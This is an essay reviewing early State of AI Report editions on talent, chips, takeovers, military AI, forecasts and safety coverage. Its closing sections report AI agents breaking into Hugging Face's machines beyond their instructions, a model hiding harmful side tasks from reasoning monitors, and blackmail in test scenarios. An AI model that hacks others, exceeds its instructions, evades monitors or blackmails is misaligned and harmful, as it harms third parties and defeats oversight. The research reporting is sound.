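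Both figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which traced the careers of authors from a sample of the papers. This is a reasonable way to study successful researchers, but it cannot show what share of all Chinese AI graduates went abroad, because it leaves out everyone who never published at NeurIPS.

Most international students who earned a doctorate in the United States stayed there. The deck's "almost 90%" rounds up 88% for Chinese students and 85% for international students in general. According to a later slide, 92% of leading international graduates were working in the country and 80% intended to stay. VentureBeat credited these figures to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because a graduate who intends to stay may not get a visa. Hogarth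 and Benaich illustrated this problem with President Trump's 2020 suspension of H-1B work visas, which drew eight federal lawsuits and objections from hundreds of universities.

China's share has grown since then. When MacroPolo repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022, 47% of the authors had a first degree from China. The share of authors working in the United States had fallen from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China had risen from 11% to 28%. Researchers returning to China probably explain little of this shift. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, followed up 100 of the Chinese researchers who had worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there. China seems to have gained mainly by training more researchers and keeping them.

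### Huawei, TSMC and the control of chips

A government can restrict the supply of chips much faster than it can train researchers. Huawei designed its own phone processors but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, and TSMC used American equipment. In May 2020 the United States began requiring foreign manufacturers to get a licence before using such equipment to make certain chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders on 15 May, and Huawei expected to run out of chips by mid-September. Huawei had just become the first company other than Apple or Samsung in nine years to lead the smartphone market.

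Huawei turned to SMIC, a chipmaker in Shanghai, but TSMC's research budget alone matched SMIC's entire revenue. By the time the deck came out, SMIC faced American sanctions too. China had set up another state-backed chip fund, worth $29 billion, and two government-backed companies had hired more than 100 engineers from TSMC by offering up to two and a half times their pay. One of these companies, HSMC, closed in 2021 despite its money and experienced staff. In 2023, after a long delay caused by the American restrictions, SMIC made an advanced phone chip for Huawei.

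Hogarth and Benaich put China's chip imports at $200 billion a year, less than the $260 billion in their 2018 edition. The actual figure had risen to about $300 billion, so they understated China's dependence on imported chips.

The United States was also weak in chip manufacturing. American companies designed over half the world's advanced chips, but US factories made only 12% of them. A Senate bill, the CHIPS for America Act, would have provided $22 billion for manufacturing and research, and TSMC planned a $12 billion factory in Arizona. Congress passed a larger version of the bill in 2022, with about $39 billion for manufacturing alone, and the Arizona factory began production in late 2024.

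The United States has since partly relaxed the wider chip controls it imposed on China in 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older AI chip. It still refused to allow sales of the newest models.

### Takeovers and military AI

Governments were also giving themselves more power over takeovers, as Hogarth had predicted in his essay on AI nationalism. Germany lowered the foreign stake that could trigger a review from 25% to 10% for AI, robotics and chip companies. Britain gained the power to examine mergers involving AI companies, even those with revenues of just over £1 million.

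Hogarth and Benaich wrote that governments had blocked "the vast majority" of cross-border chip takeovers, and listed eight bids. Governments had stopped five of the six that were settled. But the listed bids were prominent, disputed cases, and the list would not have included smaller purchases that went through without trouble.

They expected the next major test to be Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone. Nvidia had agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its designs to many competing chipmakers, and Hermann Hauser, who helped found the company, argued that its other customers could no longer trust it to be neutral if Nvidia owned it. He also argued that Nvidia would cut British jobs, and he feared that American ownership would let the US government decide which companies could use Arm's designs. His objection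 about neutrality was the strongest, because it would have applied to any buyer that competed with Arm's customers, whatever its nationality.

The military slides showed that methods used in games could also be applied to combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a simulated dogfighting contest, and a program from the company Heron Systems beat a human fighter pilot 5–0. It used reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had for StarCraft. The simulator gave the program exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft's sensors could not provide. The Defense Secretary set 2024 as the date for a contest between real aircraft, and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Hogarth and Benaich also reported that the budget of the Pentagon's AI centre had grown from $93 million to $238 million in a year, but cautioned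 that the practical effect of military AI was still unclear.

### The predictions of 2020

Hogarth and Benaich graded the eight predictions in October 2021. They gave themselves five grades of "Yes", one "Sort of" and two of "No".

| Prediction for the next 12 months | Grade | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| The first model with 10 trillion parameters appears | Yes | Microsoft showed that it could train models of up to 32 trillion |
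| Attention-based networks, such as transformers, achieve the best results in computer vision | Yes | Vision transformers led on ImageNet |
| A major corporate AI laboratory shuts down after a change of strategy | Sort of | Alibaba's laboratory "fizzles out" in a restructuring |
| Chinese and European military AI startups raise over $100 million in total | No | Funding did not reach this level |
| A leading AI drug discovery startup goes public or sells for over $1 billion | Yes | Recursion and Exscientia went public |
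| DeepMind makes a major breakthrough in biology beyond AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes | Yes | DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 |
| Facebook makes a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality | No | "Nothing major" |
| Nvidia does not complete its purchase of Arm | Yes | The deal was incomplete and under investigation |

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 31 people had predicted how many of the 2020 predictions the report's authors would mark as true. The median forecast in *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) was four, so the five marked true were slightly more than expected. The result was also better than the report's overall hit rate, which was 48% in 2026.

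The grade for the 10-trillion-parameter model was too generous. Microsoft had shown that its software could handle a model of that size, which is much easier than training one to do anything useful, and Hogarth and Benaich admitted it was unclear whether such models would learn better than existing ones. The scorecard also made the prediction harder to meet by adding the word "dense", which means that a model uses all its parameters for every input. Alibaba researchers described a 10-trillion-parameter model a week after the 12 months ended, but it used only some of its parameters at a time.

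The prediction about vision was a good one. Google's vision transformer cut each image into small squares and processed them much as a language model processes words. It set a record of 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, which stood until a network that combined attention with older methods scored 90.88%.

The Arm prediction turned out to be right, but the State of AI Report graded it before the outcome was known. The report said the deal had missed its deadline, although Nvidia had originally allowed about 18 months, until March 2022. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, after the US Federal Trade Commission had sued to block it.

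## What the three editions said about AI safety, and what later editions added

AI safety is work to stop AI systems causing serious harm through unintended behaviour, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of that work that aims to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. The word "alignment" does not appear in the 2018 or 2020 deck, and the closest match is "misaligned", which the 2020 deck uses to describe tilted photographs.

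The word "safety" appears twice in the 2018 edition, once about altered images and once in a list of tasks for self-driving cars. It appears seven times in the 2020 edition, but four of those uses concern self-driving cars and one concerns visitors to a Chinese safari park. Only one slide uses the phrase "AI safety".

The decks covered related subjects at much greater length than AI safety. The table lists the main slides, with the number of slides in brackets for 2018 and 2020.

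| Edition | AI safety, including misuse | Bias and explanation | Privacy and surveillance | Governance, weapons and public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Altered images that fool vision systems (3), fake video (1) | Biased models (4), explaining a model's decisions (4) | Privacy (5), Chinese cameras (1) | Google's work for the Pentagon (1), opinion surveys (13) |
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter, a forecast of human-level AI | Gender bias in Google's translations | Surveillance in Xinjiang | Failed ethics boards at Google and DeepMind, American attitudes to AI |
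| 2020 | Explainability as a part of AI safety (1), laws on fake video (1) | Bias in GPT-3 (1), Google's fairness tools (1) | Facial recognition (9), private machine learning (4), sanctions over Xinjiang (1) | Ethical risks (1), automated decisions (1), military AI (6), principles and ethics codes (2) |

### Altered images and public fears in 2018

The three slides on altered images deal with a real weakness in vision systems. An attacker works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, then moves each pixel a tiny step in the harmful direction:

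altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, and ε is a step too small for a person to notice. A typical image classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers, so tiny changes to each can add up to a different answer. In the best-known example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

Benaich and Hogarth called such attacks "serious safety challenges" and showed a vision system that no longer detected pedestrians at a crossing. The warning was reasonable, but they mixed up some of the methods. They described the noise added to the panda photograph as "universal", although the researchers had calculated it for that one image. Another attack, a printed patch that makes a classifier label what it is shown as a toaster, does work across many scenes. They put this patch under a headline about "imperceptible changes",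 although it is a bright sticker that anyone can see.

All three slides are about an attacker. None of the slides on reinforcement learning covers the fact that a system can also go wrong by doing exactly what its reward encourages. OpenAI had published an example in 2016, in which a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles hitting targets. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

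The edition's other slides on harm dealt mostly with people's use of AI. One warned that cheaper fake video would help propagandists. Another covered Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and said that over 4,500 Google employees had signed a petition to quit if the company stayed involved. The petition actually asked Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen employees resigned. Four weeks before the edition came out, Google had said it would not renew the contract.

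Benaich and Hogarth mention the possibility that AI could threaten humanity only when reporting the Brookings survey of 1,535 American internet users, who were optimistic about AI overall but expected it to reduce privacy and destroy jobs. The next headline adds that AI "represents a threat to human beings", without specifying the threat. Respondents could have meant anything from unemployment to killer robots.

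### Ethics boards and a forecast in 2019

The 2019 edition paid more attention to who controls AI companies, and covered the failure of ethics boards at Google and DeepMind. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members. DeepMind reportedly made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014, but the companies never disclosed who sat on it.

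The edition also covered OpenAI's charter of April 2018, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. This was an unusual commitment for an AI laboratory, but OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

The forecast of human-level AI came from a survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median respondent estimated a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person.

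In the same survey, 34% expected such machines to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26% expected them to be good. The respondents were not experts, so their answers are evidence of public worry but a poor guide to the actual risk.

### Two predictions that touched on safety

In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major research institution would "go dark" for geopolitical reasons. They later marked the prediction correct, citing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studies alignment, and OpenAI, which had held back the full version of GPT-2.

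MIRI said in November 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default, partly because its results might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Neither organisation gave geopolitics as its reason. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

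The grade should have been "Sort of" at best. Some researchers did become more secretive, as predicted, but OpenAI had already written in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The two examples were among the most important AI safety news of the year, but the State of AI Report used them to confirm a forecast about rivalry between states.

Hogarth and Benaich gave a "No" to their 2019 prediction that a major AI company would substantially change its governance. OpenAI made such a change in March 2019, when it set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, but that was three months before the prediction. During the forecast period, Facebook created an independent board to review its decisions on users' posts. This was a real change in governance, but it had little to do with AI, so "No" was a fair grade.

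A year later, Hogarth and Benaich reported that DeepMind had been privately negotiating to become a non-profit with more independence from Google. Its founders had reportedly argued that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google refused and moved ethical oversight of DeepMind to its own council.

### Explainability and facial recognition in 2020

The 2020 edition's only slide on "AI safety" is about explaining a model's predictions with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction when added.

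Suppose a model gives an average person a 24% chance of having a high income. The estimate rises to 34% given only the person's age, 44% given only their education, and 50% given both. Age adds 10 percentage points when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. Education gets the other 18 points of the 26-point increase. But age can affect education but not the reverse, so the newer method on the slide, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the order with age first. It gives 10 points to age and 16 to education.

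The method can help a developer detect when a model relies on the wrong information, but it would not show whether a more capable system will do what its users want in an unfamiliar situation. It came from researchers at Faculty, a London AI company in which Hogarth had invested, although the text of the slide does not name the company.

Hogarth and Benaich covered GPT-3's risks in a single slide, which showed biased text about religion. In a test of misuse in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, people could tell whether GPT-3 or a person had written a short news article only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The deck does not include this result, although it was probably the clearest evidence until then that language models could produce convincing propaganda.

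Facial recognition received nine slides, and here the evidence of harm was strong. Detroit police had arrested Michael Oliver and Robert Williams after software wrongly matched them to images of suspects. Oliver had tattoos on his arms, unlike the man in the video. Hogarth and Benaich thought these cases were "likely just the tip of the iceberg", and more wrongful arrests later came to light. In 2024 Detroit agreed to stop its police from arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone.

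The 2020 edition also described Clearview, a company that had collected billions of photographs from the web and sold its face search to over 600 law enforcement agencies. But it got an important British case wrong, saying that judges had ruled against Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020, seven weeks before the report came out. The duty to check for discrimination, which the slide describes as a new precedent, came from the appeal ruling.

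The slide on official AI principles came closer to addressing human control. It covers the American defence department's principles, which require that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hogarth and Benaich instead highlighted a question about whether conditions in the field still matched the training data. They also reported that NeurIPS now required authors to include a statement on the possible effects of their work on society. The conference replaced these statements with a checklist the following year.

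### Could the early editions have covered alignment?

There was enough published research for at least a few slides. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one each time. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

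probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The robot then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that the judge could assess answers too difficult to check directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, came out three weeks before the 2019 edition. It described how a model might learn a different goal from the one it was trained for and behave well only until its developers released it.

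The most surprising omission from the 2020 edition is *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, which appeared four weeks earlier. The paper applied the backflip method to language models. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries. The method mattered commercially as well as for safety, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. The 2020 deck covered model size in several slides but had no slide on this way of getting better results from a smaller model.

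The choices made in the three editions can reasonably be defended. Alignment was a tiny field. Even in 2021, seven leading organisations had fewer than 100 alignment researchers between them, equivalent to under half a percent of the 22,000 AI specialists with doctorates whom Element AI had counted in 2018. Alignment experiments mostly used games and simulations, and the field's most serious concerns were about systems that did not exist, while facial recognition had already put innocent people in jail.

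A small field like alignment can still deserve a slide. The 2020 edition had room for software that straightens photographs and for synthetic tennis videos, and the 2019 edition made a prediction about quantum machine learning, which only about four startups were pursuing. The State of AI Report also said that AI would speed up progress in every area of technology. If that was right, an obvious question was whether people could control it. Covering present harms was a good choice, but it does not explain why the report left out alignment completely.

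### Safety becomes a subject of its own

The coverage changed in 2021, when Hogarth and Benaich labelled five of that edition's 188 slides "AI Safety" and another six "AI Governance". They called alignment "the critical field of research" within AI safety and asked whether too few people were working on it.

The first of the safety slides presents a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Using the human brain as a guide, Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She then projected when falling costs and better methods would make that affordable, with a median date of 2052. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with the brain. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had circulated a draft of the forecast a year earlier than the slide, two weeks before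 the 2020 edition came out.

The next slide reports that 68% of 524 machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. Hogarth and Benaich called this an "overwhelming majority", which is too strong for about two-thirds. The survey defined safety broadly, as deploying AI in ways that do not harm humanity, so some respondents may have been thinking of bias or privacy.

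The count of alignment researchers was original to the report and was its most useful contribution to the subject. It quantified a shortage that people in the field had mostly described in general terms. Anthropic, a new company founded by former OpenAI employees, had the highest share, with alignment researchers making up 42% of its staff. The report also introduced smaller groups such as Redwood Research, which then had ten people.

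The 2021 edition also included an argument against secrecy. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, thought outside researchers needed access to large models to study their dangers. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse, so people who took safety seriously already disagreed about whether to publish models.

The fifth edition, in October 2022, was the first with a safety section. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2022* (2022) called it a "new section!" and gave it the place in the list of main subjects that talent had held in 2021. Benaich, Hogarth and colleagues (2022) limited the section to "catastrophic risks that highly-capable future AI systems could pose to us". In 2020, by contrast, nearly all the slides on harm were about systems already in use.

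Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated in *State of AI Report 2022* that large AI laboratories employed 300 safety researchers, compared with under 100 a year earlier. The field had probably grown quickly, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because the 2021 count covered only long-term alignment research and included university groups.

### Hogarth's essay and government role

Hogarth made the argument much more forcefully in April 2023, in a Financial Times essay titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems they did not know how to control, with no democratic oversight. He cited the 2021 count and wrote that only about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment. He suggested moving the most dangerous research to a secure international facility, which resembles the global body he had proposed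 in his 2018 essay on AI nationalism. By 2023 he was more worried about the technology itself than about competition between countries, which he had mainly feared in 2018.

Two months later the British government appointed Hogarth to chair a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial budget of £100 million. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built such models or safety tools for them. The taskforce could hire safety researchers itself, which gave him a chance to act on the shortage his report had measured. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and began testing companies' models for dangerous abilities.

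### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Safety has remained one of the report's main subjects since Hogarth left. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) listed it beside research, industry and politics. That edition had 300 slides, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*. In 2026, safety took up nearly a fifth of the essay introducing the new edition.

Much of that space covered events that had already happened. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in which AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. Some recognised that cheating was unethical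 and outside their instructions, but joined anyway.

This resembles the boat-racing program of 2016, which also pursued a score in a way its designers had not wanted, but this time another company was harmed. It also complicates the old dispute about open models, because Hugging Face could not use leading American models to investigate the break-in. Their safeguards blocked requests containing the attackers' code, so Hugging Face used an openly available Chinese model instead.

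Benaich also reported experiments on supervision and training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at hiding harmful side tasks from monitors that read only its written reasoning. When the monitors could also see its actions, they almost always caught it. Anthropic trained a model on documents explaining the values it wanted the model to have and on stories illustrating those values. This cut the rate of blackmail in fictional scenarios from 65% to 19%.

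After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning work, and Anthropic paused or reversed selected research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and employees of several leading laboratories called for slower progress and international coordination. Hogarth had called for a slowdown three years earlier, when most such calls came from outside the companies. According to Benaich, the remaining disagreements are about who could order a pause, when work could restart, and how anyone would check that a company had complied.
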